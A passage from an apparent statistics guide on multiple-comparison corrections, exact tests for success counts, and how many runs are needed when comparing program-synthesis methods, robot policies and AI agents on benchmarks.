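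If all the methods are equal, every declared difference is false, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. When there are many real differences, the Benjamini–Hochberg method allows more false positives in exchange for more power. This is reasonable for choosing which methods to study further, but less so when a paper presents each difference as a separate finding.

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests, and tests of pairs that share a method are not independent. Shaffer cites a simulation suggesting that their procedure still works for pairwise comparisons. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version is valid under any dependence but has stricter thresholds, and it finds six differences on Syllables.

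The table below compares the main corrections on this row. For each one, it also gives the number of tasks, out of the 29 in the 2015 study, on which lexicase selection would have been significantly better than both rivals.

| Correction | What it keeps at 5% | Differences on Syllables, out of 15 pairs | Lexicase wins in 2015, out of 29 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | False-positive rate of each test | 8 | 10 |
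| Bonferroni | Family-wise error rate | 5 | 7 |
| Holm | Family-wise error rate | 5 | 8 |
| Shaffer, S1 | Family-wise error rate | 5 | 9 |
| Shaffer, S2 | Family-wise error rate | 6 | 9 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | False discovery rate | 7 | 10 |

The choice of correction changes the number of wins but not the overall conclusion, since lexicase selection is well ahead in every row of the table. A researcher who tried all six corrections and reported the most favourable result would lose the protection that each one offers, so researchers should choose a correction before they see the results.

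Holm's method is a sensible default because it is simple, widely available and valid under any dependence between the tests. S2 is better for comparing all pairs if you have software that implements it.

### When the results seem to contradict each other

With Holm's correction, the Syllables results show no significant difference between HAHD and size-neutral UMAD, or between size-neutral UMAD and the benchmark operators, but HAHD is significantly better than the benchmark operators. These results are consistent because a nonsignificant result means only that the data did not establish a difference, not that the success rates are equal. HAHD has 13 more successes than size-neutral UMAD, which has 14 more than the benchmark operators. Neither gap is large enough to be significant, but the combined gap of 27 is.

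A compact letter display summarises such results by giving each method one or more letters. Two methods share a letter if the test found no significant difference between them. For Syllables with Holm's correction, the display is:

| Method | Successes | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| HAHD | 51 | a |
| Shrinking UMAD | 48 | ab |
| Size-neutral UMAD | 38 | abc |
| High-rate replacement | 28 | bc |
| Benchmark operators | 24 | c |
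| Growing UMAD | 21 | c |

Each letter marks a set of methods that don't differ significantly from each other, and to which no other method can be added. HAHD, shrinking UMAD and size-neutral UMAD share the letter a. High-rate replacement can't be added to this set because it differs significantly from HAHD. HAHD shares no letter with the benchmark operators, so it differs significantly from them. The six rows of letters contain the results of all 15 tests.

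Older displays drew a line beside each set of methods that did not differ significantly, which works only if those methods are next to each other when sorted by their results. *An Algorithm for a Letter-Based Representation of All-Pairwise Comparisons* (Piepho, 2004) shows how to turn any set of pairwise p-values into letters. This is useful when methods have different numbers of runs, because a method with few runs may not differ significantly from one with a very different success rate, while two methods with many runs and closer success rates do differ significantly.

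The letters can change a lot when the result for one borderline pair changes. If shrinking UMAD differs significantly from high-rate replacement, as S2 finds, we need only two letters. HAHD and shrinking UMAD get a, size-neutral UMAD gets ab, and the other three methods get b. The display then appears to show two clear groups with one method in between, although the success counts are the same.

Letters can also lead readers to treat methods that share one as equally good. *Re-engineering CLDs*, part of the guide to emmeans, an R package for comparing estimates, points out that these letters draw attention to the pairs for which the test found no significant difference. It suggests giving methods a shared letter either only if they differ significantly, or only if the data show that their difference is smaller than a margin chosen in advance.

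The second alternative requires much more data. On Syllables, the data can't establish that any two methods are within ten percentage points of each other, even if we follow the guide's usual practice and don't correct these tests for the number of pairs. The benchmark operators and growing UMAD come closest, with 24 and 21 successes, but they would count as equivalent only if the margin were widened to about 13 points. With 100 runs per method, a shared letter is therefore weak evidence that two methods perform similarly.

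### Is an overall test needed first?

Some researchers first test whether all the methods have the same true success rate, and compare pairs only if that overall test is significant. García and Herrera describe this routine in machine learning, where the first step is often a test on ranks across many data sets. For success counts on one task, the overall test is a chi-squared test on the whole row. On Syllables, its p-value is 0.000001.

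Holm's method doesn't need a preliminary overall test, because the proof that it controls the family-wise error rate doesn't rely on one. The method in effect already includes an overall test, since it declares no differences if the smallest p-value is above 0.05/m. Hommel (1988) showed that Holm's method follows from applying a Bonferroni test to every combination of the null hypotheses, including the combination of all of them.

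Requiring a significant overall test before comparing pairs can only remove findings. Suppose six methods succeed 39, 50, 50, 50, 50 and 61 times out of 100. The overall p-value is 0.085, so a researcher with this requirement would stop there. But the pair with 39 and 61 successes has a Holm-adjusted p-value of 0.045. The overall test misses this difference because it averages the evidence over all six methods, four of which have identical results.

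Conversely, the overall test can be significant when no pair is significant after Holm's correction. On Vectors Summed in the 2018 table, the six methods succeeded 11, 9, 3, 9, 7 and 1 times. The overall p-value is 0.033, but the most different pair has a Holm-adjusted p-value of 0.11. This is evidence that the methods are not all equal, but it doesn't establish which ones differ. *Everything you ever wanted to know about means comparisons*, training material from the USDA's Agricultural Research Service, describes such mismatches as normal in borderline cases. It advises researchers to report them honestly and to doubt that they have found a very strong pattern.

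A significant overall test also doesn't remove the need for a correction. Shaffer warns that following one with uncorrected pairwise tests protects against false positives only when all the methods are equal. Suppose five methods are equally good and a sixth is far worse. The overall test will almost always be significant because of the sixth method, and the ten uncorrected tests among the five equal methods then have about a 29% chance of producing at least one false positive. With only three methods, this shortcut is safe, because if one method differs from the other two, only one equal pair can produce a false positive.

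## Which tests to correct together

Holm's correction limits the chance of a false positive only within the family of tests it is applied to. Helmuth and colleagues applied it to each of their 25 tasks separately, so each task had its own 5% risk. If all six methods were equally good on every task and the tasks were independent, the chance of at least one false positive across the 25 tasks could be as high as 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72%.

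They could instead have treated the whole table as one family of 25 × 15 = 375 tests. That would bring the chance of at least one false positive back down to 5%, but the smallest p-value would then have to be below 0.05/375, or about 0.00013, for any difference to count as significant.

The table below shows how the choice of family would affect the study's main result, the number of tasks on which a new method was significantly better than the benchmark operators. All rows use Yates's correction, and all but the first use Holm's method.

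| Family | Tests in each family | First threshold | Wins for size-neutral UMAD | Wins for shrinking UMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 0.05 | 13 | 12 |
| Comparisons with the benchmark operators on one task | 5 | 0.01 | 11 | 11 |
| All pairs on one task (as published) | 15 | 0.0033 | 9 | 11 |
| Comparisons with the benchmark operators on all tasks | 125 | 0.0004 | 8 | 7 |
| All pairs on all tasks | 375 | 0.00013 | 6 | 6 |

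Both methods beat the benchmark operators on at least six tasks whichever family of tests we correct together, so the study's main conclusion is safe. But the lead of shrinking UMAD, by eleven wins to nine, appears with only one of the five families we tried, so we can't safely conclude that it is the better method.

The 72% is the chance of at least one false positive across all pairs and tasks. If all the methods were equal, we would expect false positives in at most 1.25 of the 25 rows, and about 0.04 false wins for size-neutral UMAD over the benchmark operators in the whole table. Chance therefore can't explain nine wins, but it could explain one that barely passed. On Negative to Zero, for example, shrinking UMAD's 82 successes against 62 give a p-value of 0.0028, just below the first threshold of 0.0033. A paper that singled out that task would need stronger evidence than one that reported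 the overall pattern.

### Correcting within tasks or across them

Robotics researchers have made both choices. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) compared robot policies trained on a single task with policies first trained on hundreds of tasks. The team, at Toyota Research Institute, used a sequential test to compare every pair of policies on each task and applied Bonferroni's correction within the task. They did not adjust across tasks because the confidence levels for individual tests would have been "too stringent", and they told readers that false positives were therefore not controlled across a whole plot.

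The stricter correction would have made true differences harder to detect. One of their simulated experiments compared three policies on 16 tasks, with 200 runs per policy on most tasks. If two policies had true success rates of 50% and 70%, a chi-squared test without Yates's correction would detect the difference about 96% of the time when correcting for the three pairs on one task, and 79% of the time when correcting for all 48 pairs across the tasks. The real-robot experiments had only 50 runs per policy, so correcting across three tasks instead of one would reduce the power from about 36% to 23%. Their reason for avoiding the stricter correction is therefore better for the real robots than for the simulations.

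The team's choice to treat each task as a separate family matters most for isolated results. Policies given the broader training and then finetuned on the task beat the single-task policies on 3 of the 16 simulated tasks under normal conditions, and on 10 when the team changed things like lighting and textures. They lost on one task in each condition, a different one each time. With 16 separate families, one false positive would not be surprising.

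The team investigated both losses. When the task was to turn a cup upside down, the robot never left its starting position in 89 of 200 runs, so that loss has a visible cause. On the plate-stacking task, they found no systematic failure, only generally poor performance. That loss could still be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than its significance within one task suggests.

In *When One Step Is Enough*, Sujit, Nunziante and colleagues (2026) applied Bonferroni's correction across the tasks in each group of 4, 10 or 50 tasks. They tested whether robot policies that calculate each movement in several numerical steps would work as well with a single step. Each test compared two versions of one model, so there was only one pair per task and nothing to correct within a task. Their plots use two stars for differences that survive the correction and one star for those that pass only at the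 uncorrected 0.05 level.

Marking both kinds of result is especially useful here because a strict correction makes differences harder to find, which favours the claim that one step is enough. For the FLOWER model, three tasks in the LIBERO benchmark showed a significant difference before correction, all in favour of more steps, and none did after it. With 40 tasks, we would expect about two such results by chance, so the three are weak evidence, but marking them lets readers judge for themselves. For their main claim in simulation, Sujit and colleagues also used equivalence tests, which can show that a difference is smaller than a chosen margin.

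In the real-robot trials, they tested six models on four tasks and applied Holm's correction across the four tasks separately for each model. Three of the 24 comparisons were significant. If all 24 had been corrected together, the one with the largest p-value of those three would have narrowly missed significance. Its p-value, calculated from the published figures, is 0.00235, and the threshold would have been 0.05/22, or 0.00227.

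### Comparing every method with one baseline

A researcher who has developed a new method often wants to know only whether it beats each established one. With k methods, that takes k − 1 tests per task, so the 2018 study would have needed five per task instead of 15.

On Last Index of Zero in the 2018 table, HAHD succeeded 49 times and the benchmark operators 29 times, which gives a p-value of 0.0059. Among all 15 pairs, this p-value is the sixth smallest, so its threshold is 0.005 and the difference is not significant. Among only the five comparisons with the benchmark operators, it is the largest, so its threshold is 0.05 and the difference is significant.

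The saving grows with the number of methods. Helmuth and Abdelhady (2020), in *Benchmarking Parent Selection for Program Synthesis by Genetic Programming*, compared 21 parent selection methods on 12 tasks, with 100 runs of each method per task. This gives 210 pairs of methods per task. When success rates are near 50%, the most different pair would need a gap of 27 successes to be significant after correction for all 210 pairs. It would need a gap of 23 after correction for only the 20 comparisons with standard lexicase selection, and 15 in a single test. Their short paper mainly reports each method's average rank and mentions that only some of the differences were significant.

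*A Multiple Comparison Procedure for Comparing Several Treatments with a Control* (Dunnett, 1955) presents a test for comparisons with one baseline. Unlike Bonferroni's correction, the test accounts for the baseline runs that all the comparisons share. This raises the significance threshold only slightly, from 0.01 to about 0.012 for five comparisons with equal numbers of runs. Dunnett designed the test for averages of normally distributed measurements, so for success rates it is an approximation that needs many runs.

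Running the baseline more often also helps, because its runs count in every comparison. The usual rule is to give it about √(k − 1) times as many runs as each of the other methods. If the 2018 study had divided its 600 runs per task this way, the benchmark operators would have had about 185 runs and each new method 83. For methods with similar success rates, the standard error of each comparison would have been about 7% smaller without any additional runs.

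The researcher must choose the baseline without looking at the results. If they compare the new method with whichever rival did worst, the smaller family of tests leaves out comparisons they could have reported.

### When adding a method changes a result

The size of the family also depends on which methods are in the study. On Syllables, shrinking UMAD did better than high-rate replacement, but the difference just missed Holm's threshold, with a p-value of 0.0056 against 0.0050. If the study had left out growing UMAD, one of the weakest methods on that task, only ten pairs would have remained, the threshold for this pair would have been 0.05/7, or 0.0071, and the difference would have been significant. Removing any one of the other three methods would have had the same effect, although their runs provide no evidence about the two methods being compared.

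Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues showed how common this is in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (2023). They used published accuracies of 23 methods for classifying time series, such as heartbeats or sensor readings, on 108 data sets. They compared the methods with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the differences in accuracy between two methods across all the data sets, and applied Holm's correction to all pairs.

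They then picked four methods and repeatedly added four of the remaining 19, which can be done in 3,876 ways. For one group of four leading methods, these additions produced four different patterns of significant differences within the original group. The most common pattern appeared 1,876 times, less than half the cases, and the rarest appeared 123 times.

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues conclude that researchers should control the risk for each pair instead of for the whole study. They recommend a grid that shows, for each pair, the average difference, the numbers of wins, ties and losses, and an uncorrected p-value. They have several arguments for this:

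- Two studies can reach opposite conclusions about the same pair from the same data.
- A researcher who wants to claim that a new method is "not significantly worse" than the best existing one can add methods until the difference is no longer significant.
- Correction reduces false positives only by missing more real differences, and it is unclear why the first matters more.
- A proper correction would have to include every version of a method that its developers tried and discarded, which is not feasible.

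This instability has limits. Under Holm's correction, adding a method to the comparison can remove an existing pair's significance but never create it, and it removes significance only if some of the new comparisons are not clear-cut. If the new method loses decisively to all the others, Holm's procedure tests its pairs first, and the thresholds for the remaining pairs don't change. For example, if growing UMAD had never succeeded on Syllables, shrinking UMAD's advantage over high-rate replacement would have been significant.

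The same happens in one of their examples, which compares five classifiers. MultiROCKET beats H-InceptionTime with an uncorrected p-value of 0.0149, which is above Holm's threshold of 0.0125 for that pair. Removing ResNet, by far the weakest of the five, changes nothing. Removing ROCKET, which performs about as well as H-InceptionTime, makes all six remaining pairs significant.

Also, only borderline results lose significance when a study adds methods. On Mirror Image in the 2015 table, lexicase selection had 78 successes and tournament selection had 46, a difference that would stay significant until the study had well over 100 methods. Finding that a method is "not significantly worse" is weak evidence with or without a correction, because a researcher can get the same result by doing too few runs.

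The argument about discarded versions is the strongest of the four. If a team tries 20 versions of its method and reports the luckiest, a correction for the published pairs does not account for that choice. But the team can run the chosen version again with new random seeds and report only the new runs, which removes the advantage of luck in the original runs. Rerunning does not help if the team has tuned the method to the benchmark's particular tasks.

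The 23 methods form 253 pairs, so without correction we would expect about 13 p-values below 0.05 even if all the methods were equally good. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues ask readers to treat the p-values as descriptions of how strongly two methods differ on the benchmark, but their software prints those below 0.05 in bold by default. Many readers will probably take the bold type as a claim of significance.

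Authors can avoid most of the problem by publishing the success counts and uncorrected p-values alongside the corrected results. A reader who cares about only one pair, or who wants to combine two studies, can then apply a different correction.

### The dispute over correcting at all

Statisticians have disagreed for decades about which tests to correct together. Ryan (1962) put one position in a title, *The Experiment as the Unit for Computing Rates of Error*. On this view, a study that makes many comparisons should not have a greater chance of producing a false finding than a study that makes one. But it is hard to decide what counts as one experiment. The 2018 paper could count as one experiment, as four (one for each table of success counts) or as 38 (one for each row in those tables). The same runs of size-neutral UMAD appear in all four tables.

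Rothman (1990) took the opposite position in *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons*. Corrections guard against the possibility that chance explains every difference in the data, and Rothman thought no scientist should start by assuming that it does. He also argued that reducing false positives means missing more discoveries, and that researchers should be willing to follow leads that may turn out to be wrong.

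The first of these arguments has some force for benchmarks, because nobody believes that all six methods in the 2018 study are equally good on every task. But Holm's method doesn't assume that they are, and the correction still matters for pairs that may be almost equal, such as size-neutral and shrinking UMAD. Rothman's second argument is harder to answer, because it depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A false lead wastes little time if someone can check it overnight with another 100 simulated runs, but a lot if checking it takes weeks of work with a real robot.

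Rubin (2021) argues in *When to Adjust Alpha During Multiple Testing* that whether to correct depends on the claim. A correction is necessary if a researcher will claim success when at least one of several tests is significant, because each test is another chance to be wrong. No correction is necessary if the claim requires every test to be significant, or if each test supports only its own separate claim.

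All three cases occur in the program synthesis studies. The claim "UMAD beats the benchmark operators on at least one task" needs a correction across tasks, but "UMAD beats the benchmark operators on Syllables" doesn't if the researcher would have reported that result either way. "Lexicase selection beats both rivals on this task" requires both tests to be significant. If one rival is in fact as good as lexicase selection, the researcher would make this claim wrongly only if the test against that rival gave a false positive, which happens at most 5% of the time. Helmuth and Spector could therefore have skipped Holm's correction for this claim if they had planned to make it about lexicase selection. They would then have counted ten wins instead of eight.

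Rubin's rule seems the most useful of these positions for benchmark tables, but it is easy to abuse. An author can describe 375 tests as 375 separate claims and then put the three most impressive in the abstract. Those three were selected from all 375 results, so they need a correction for all 375 tests.

In *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012) suggest estimating all the differences together in one model, which pulls extreme and uncertain estimates towards the rest. This makes false claims less likely without a separate correction, but the results then depend on the model's assumptions.

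### Fixing the family in advance

In the first table of this section, size-neutral UMAD has from 6 to 13 wins depending on the family of tests, so a researcher who chose the family after seeing the results could make the method look about twice as successful. The simplest protection is to write down the intended claims before the first run and group only tests that could support the same claim.

Choosing fewer comparisons in advance can also increase power. The main table in the 2018 paper marks only differences from the benchmark operators and from size-neutral UMAD, which make up nine of the 15 pairs per task. If Helmuth and colleagues had committed to these nine beforehand, their first Holm threshold would have been 0.0056 instead of 0.0033.

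A study may also need different standards for exploring and for drawing conclusions. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked whether telling a chatbot to be friendly, for example, also makes it less professional. For each of eight language models in two kinds of conversation, they examined 156 combinations of a requested style and another trait. They used an uncorrected threshold of 0.05 to help choose one side effect per model and kind of conversation for further experiments, and Holm-corrected tests to report how common side effects were. If there were no side effects, about eight of the 156 combinations would pass the uncorrected threshold by chance. That is acceptable for a shortlist, especially because the follow-up experiments used new messages.

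Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, organised their tests around three hypotheses about systems that look up documents before answering a question. They fixed the hypotheses and the test for each one before the main experiments. The first hypothesis was that the eight parts of such a system affect each other's usefulness. They planned to test all 28 pairs of parts jointly at the 0.05 level, and then each pair at 0.05/28, or 0.0018. The other two hypotheses had their own tests, which did not count towards the 28. No outside registry recorded the plan's date, so readers have to trust the authors about the timing.

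Levy and colleagues planned to run 242 configurations but completed 167, because they dropped 63 after a separate test and another 12 timed out. Estimating all the pairs directly would have required 232 parameters, too many for the data they had, so they instead added up the parts' separate gains and compared the total with the improvement the combined system achieved. They published the original plan and listed the changes, so readers can see that this analysis was not the one they had planned.

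## What few runs can and cannot show

Helmuth and Spector could do 100 runs per method because the runs were automated. In robotics, a person usually has to reset the scene after every attempt. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, put the usual number at 10 to 60 runs per setting. Runs of large AI agents are expensive too, and many papers report only one run per task. With so few runs, the choice of test matters much more than it does with 100, and some comparisons can't reach significance whatever the results are.

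### The smallest p-value a design can reach

Suppose two methods make five runs each, and one always succeeds while the other always fails. Fisher's exact test treats the total of five successes in ten runs as fixed. If the methods are equally good, any five of the ten runs are equally likely to be the successes. Of the 252 possible sets of five runs, only two consist entirely of one method's runs, so the p-value is 2/252, or 0.0079. This is the smallest p-value the test can produce with five runs per method.

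With n runs each, the smallest p-value from Fisher's test is 2/C(2n, n), where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n runs out of 2n. The chi-squared test has a lower limit too:

| Runs per method | Fisher's exact test | Chi-squared, uncorrected | Chi-squared with Yates's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.0047 | 0.034 |
| 5 | 0.0079 | 0.0016 | 0.011 |
| 6 | 0.0022 | 0.0005 | 0.0039 |
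| 7 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 | 0.0013 |

With three runs per method, Fisher's test can never reach 0.05. With six methods and 15 pairs, Holm's first threshold is 0.0033, so Fisher's test can't find any significant differences with five runs per method, even if one method solves the task every time and the other five never do. Fisher's test needs at least six runs per method to pass that threshold, and the Yates-corrected test needs seven. If we treated the 2018 study's 375 tests as one family, Fisher's test would need nine.

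Many runs don't help if there are very few successes. *Significant subgraph mining for neural network inference with multiple comparisons correction* explains that, for a given total number of successes, the p-value is smallest when they are split as unevenly as possible between the two groups. With 100 runs per method, a pair needs at least six successes in total before Fisher's test can reach 0.05, and nine before it can reach 0.0033. On Super Anagrams in the 2018 table, the two best methods had seven successes in total, so none of the 15 pairs on that task could have been significant after correction.

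### Leaving out tests that cannot reach significance

A test that cannot reach significance cannot produce a false positive, so we shouldn't have to give it a share of the 5% false-positive risk. *A Modified Bonferroni Method for Discrete Data* (Tarone, 1990) bases a correction on this idea. For k = 1, 2, 3, ..., we count the tests whose smallest possible p-value is at most 0.05/k. We stop at the first k for which the count is no larger than k, run only the tests counted at that k, and compare each p-value with 0.05/k.

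For example, suppose two methods each make five runs on each of 20 tasks. On 16 tasks, both always fail or both always succeed. On the other four, one method always succeeds and the other always fails. Fisher's test gives each of these four differences a p-value of 0.0079, the smallest possible with five runs per method. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.05/20, or 0.0025, so none is significant. Tarone's method instead divides 0.05 by the smallest k for which at most k tests could reach a p-value of 0.05/k. Only these four tests could, so k is 4, the threshold is 0.0125, and all four differences are significant.

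*CALDERA*, a paper on finding genetic variants in bacteria, gives a short version of the proof. Bonferroni's bound is the sum of each test's chance of a false positive. That chance is exactly zero for a test that can't reach the threshold. At most k tests remain, each with a chance of at most 0.05/k, so the total is at most 5%. *Network-guided search for genetic heterogeneity between gene pairs* calls tests that can reach the threshold "testable" and the rest "untestable".

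In some studies the smallest possible p-value depends only on the design, so researchers can remove untestable hypotheses before collecting any data. *Multiple Test Functions and Adjusted p-Values for Test Statistics with Discrete Distributions* (2014) calls this "Step 0". When we compare two success counts, the smallest possible p-value also depends on the total number of successes, which is known only after the runs. Removing hypotheses at that point is harmless if we are comparing one pair of methods across many tasks, because the total for a task doesn't reveal which method had more successes.

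Tarone's method is not harmless when the family contains all pairs of methods on one task. If methods A and B have five successes between them, A and C also have five, and B and C have none, then A must have five and the others zero. The totals determine each method's result, so the proof no longer holds. Tarone's method is therefore safe for a family that compares the same two methods on many tasks, but not automatically for the families in the 2015 and 2018 studies.

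Later work has made Tarone's method more powerful. Hommel and Krummenauer (1998) combined it with Holm's step-down idea in *Improvements and Modifications of Tarone's Multiple Test Procedure for Discrete Data*. *Familywise Error Rate Controlling Procedures for Discrete Data* (2017) describes a correction that uses every p-value a test could produce, not just the smallest. This correction finds every difference that Tarone's original method finds, and sometimes more.

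### Working out in advance what could be significant

Before running their main experiment, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, calculated which possible results could pass their statistical test. The paper tests whether AI agents notice when information changes during a task. In one experiment, Claude Opus 5 had to book clinic appointments after the clinic's location had changed. It attempted the same set of bookings under three conditions: with no extra information, with a reminder to check the location, and with the new location on screen.

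The study's test used only discordant pairs, which are bookings that succeeded under one condition and failed under the other. If all k discordant pairs favour the same condition, the p-value is 2/2^k. The study corrected for 12 tests, so Holm's first threshold was 0.0042. For its p-value to fall below that, a comparison needed at least nine discordant pairs if all favoured the same condition, or at least 12 favouring one condition if a single pair favoured the other.

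They had planned ten bookings. One conclusion they had written down in advance was that the reminder helped and that showing the location helped further. This would have required at least 13 discordant pairs in total, and no result from ten bookings could have supported it, so they raised the number to 16 before the first run. Opus 5 then succeeded twice with the reminder and 15 times with the location on screen. All 13 discordant pairs between these two conditions favoured showing the location, and the adjusted p-value was 0.003.

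A second experiment shows that including tests that cannot reach significance can substantially raise the corrected p-values of the others. Claude Sonnet 5 approved insurance claims correctly in 1 of 10 cases without a reminder of the current policy, and in 9 of 10 with it. All eight discordant pairs favoured the reminder, giving a p-value of 0.0078, which rose to 0.078 after correction for all 12 tests. Five of the 12 belonged to experiments that never ran or never finished, and three more had at most two discordant pairs, so none of those eight tests could have been significant.

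Tarone's method would have raised the threshold to 0.0167, or to 0.0125 if we always count both clinic tests because they share a condition. The insurance result would have been significant at either threshold. But we would be choosing this correction after seeing the results, so this doesn't overturn the published analysis. Kadu and colleagues chose the family of 12 only after the insurance experiments, and they present that wider correction as a sensitivity analysis.

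### False positives with five runs

With very few runs, a test's actual false-positive rate can be far from the nominal 5%. Suppose two methods both have a true success rate of 50% and make five runs each. The ten runs then behave like ten tosses of a fair coin, with 1,024 equally likely sequences. We can list the results with the largest gaps and see which of them each test would call significant:

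| Successes | Sequences out of 1,024 | Uncorrected chi-squared | Fisher | Yates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 against 0 | 2 | 0.0016 | 0.0079 | 0.011 |
| 4 against 0, or 5 against 1 | 20 | 0.0098 | 0.048 | 0.053 |
| 3 against 0, or 5 against 2 | 40 | 0.038 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 4 against 1 | 50 | 0.058 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

At the 5% level, the uncorrected chi-squared test gives a significant result for the first three rows, which contain 62 sequences, so its false-positive rate is 6.05%. Fisher's test gives one only for the first two rows, so its rate is 2.15%. With Yates's correction, the chi-squared test gives one only for the first row, and the rate is 0.20%. The false-positive rates of these three standard tests therefore differ by up to a factor of 30 at the same nominal level.

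The false positive rate also depends on the true success rate. If the true success rate were 10% for both methods, the uncorrected test would give false positives only about 1% of the time, because both methods would nearly always have zero or one success.

The tests' false-positive rates get closer together with more runs. With ten runs and true success rates of 50%, the rate is 4.2% for the uncorrected test and 1.3% for the other two. With 100 runs, it is about 5.6% for the uncorrected test and 4.0% for the others.

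### What exact tests hold fixed

Fisher's test is conservative because it fixes both the number of runs per method and the total number of successes, which leaves few possible results. For example, with five runs for each of two methods and five successes in total, the two smallest possible p-values are 0.0079 and 0.21, so a test at the 5% level has a false-positive rate of only 0.79%.

A benchmark fixes only the number of runs, but some experiments fix both the row and column totals. *Contingency Tables*, a teaching text on the University of Vermont's website, analyses one such experiment, on tea tasting. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.0656 and Yates's correction gives 0.0662, while the uncorrected chi-squared test gives a significant result.

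Defenders of Fisher's test reply that the total number of successes gives almost no information about which method is better, so we lose little by treating it as fixed. This argument has some force, and Barnard, who invented the main alternative, later withdrew his test in favour of Fisher's. But with few runs, fixing the total reduces power considerably. According to *Conditional and Unconditional Tests (and Sample Size) Based on Multiple Comparisons*, it can lose as much as 26% of the information.

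Barnard (1947), in *Significance Tests for 2 × 2 Tables*, fixed only the number of runs. His test ranks all possible results by how strongly they suggest a difference. For any shared true success rate, we can calculate the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The shared rate is unknown, so the p-value is the highest such chance over all possible rates. Boschloo (1970) ranked the results by their Fisher p-values and did the same calculation, so his p-value is never larger than Fisher's.

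For 5 successes against 0, the chance is highest at a shared rate of 50%, which gives a p-value of 2/1,024, or 0.0020, in Boschloo's test. Fisher's test gives 0.0079. Five runs can therefore pass Holm's first threshold for 15 pairs with Boschloo's test. Its p-value is 0.021 for 4 against 0 and 0.062 for 3 against 0. Barnard's test gives the same values here when it ranks results by χ², as common software does.

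A simpler remedy is the mid-p version of Fisher's test, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. It gives 0.0040 for 5 against 0 and 0.024 for 4 against 0. It does not guarantee a false-positive rate below 5%, but it usually comes close to Boschloo's test.

Statisticians broadly agree that the traditional Fisher test is too cautious, but they prefer different replacements. Campbell (2007) compared seven tests in *Chi-Squared and Fisher–Irwin Tests of Two-by-Two Tables with Small Sample Recommendations* and recommended multiplying χ² by (N − 1)/N, where N is the total number of runs, if every expected count is at least 1, and using a version of Fisher's test otherwise. Lydersen, Fagerland and Laake (2009), in *Recommended Tests for Association in 2 × 2 Tables*, preferred Boschloo-type tests or the mid-p version, and concluded that researchers should practically never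 use the traditional Fisher test.

The two recommendations can lead to different conclusions. For 3 successes against 0 in five runs each, Campbell's χ² is 3.86, with a p-value of 0.0495, just below 0.05, whereas Boschloo's test gives a p-value of 0.062. Campbell's rule would therefore have a 6.05% false-positive rate in our example.

Boschloo's test seems the better choice before Holm's correction because the correction requires valid p-values. The test used to take too much computing, but free R and Python packages now include it. With 100 runs per method, the choice matters only for borderline results.

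Exact tests for paired data have the same problem. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* reanalyses a medical study of 21 pairs and reports a p-value of 0.070 from the traditional exact test, 0.039 from the mid-p test and 0.035 from the unconditional exact test.

### How many runs a real difference needs

A design that can reach significance may still be very unlikely to do so. If two methods have true success rates p1 and p2, the number of runs each of them needs is roughly

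n = (a + b)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

Here a depends on the significance threshold and b on the power we want. For a threshold of 0.05, a is 1.96, and for 80% power, b is 0.84. For Holm's first threshold with 15 pairs, a rises to 2.94. The formula gives:

| True success rates | Runs per method at 0.05 | Runs per method at 0.0033 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 90% | 17 | 30 |
| 5% and 25% | 46 | 84 |
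| 50% and 70% | 90 | 164 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 | 700 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 | 2,840 |

These figures are approximate, especially in the first row. Pooling the two rates in the formula gives 93 and 170 runs for 50% against 70%, and Yates's correction adds about ten to each.

Correcting for many tests raises the number of runs needed only moderately. To detect a difference between success rates of 50% and 70% at Holm's first threshold for all 375 tests in the 2018 table, each method would need about 250 runs, less than three times as many as for a single test. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. With 100 runs per method, small differences are therefore a bigger concern than the exact form of the correction.

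### Run-to-run noise in agent benchmarks

Agent benchmarks often have hundreds of tasks, but papers usually report a score from one run per task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much such scores vary on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported software problem. They tested three language models, each with two scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools) and two temperature settings, which control how randomly the model chooses its words. Each of the 12 combinations attempted the whole benchmark ten times, for 60,000 runs in all.

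For each combination, the highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to 0, which should in theory remove the randomness, did not reduce the variation. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model produced the same first 93 tokens (words or parts of words) and then phrased its next thought slightly differently. One run then searched a single file and failed, while the other searched a whole directory and succeeded.

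Results varied much more on individual tasks. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. It would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five.

The overall score varies less than it would if all tasks were equally hard. For an agent with an average score of 31.4%, equally hard tasks would give a standard deviation of 2.1 points, but the measured value was 1.0. The agent almost always solves some tasks and almost never solves others, and those tasks add little noise. These figures therefore apply to the benchmark question, not the population question.

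Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point improvement with 80% power takes nine passes through the benchmark per agent, or 4,500 runs. Detecting a one-point improvement takes 36 passes, or 18,000 runs. According to their table, a single pass can be enough to detect a ten-point improvement, but that assumes we already know the standard deviation, which we can't estimate from one pass.

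The problem is worse when the method itself produces something different each time. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that repeatedly rewrite an agent's prompts, notes or tools and keep the versions that score best. Two attempts with the same method can produce agents of different quality, so testing one agent more times cannot replace repeating the whole process, as with trained robot policies.

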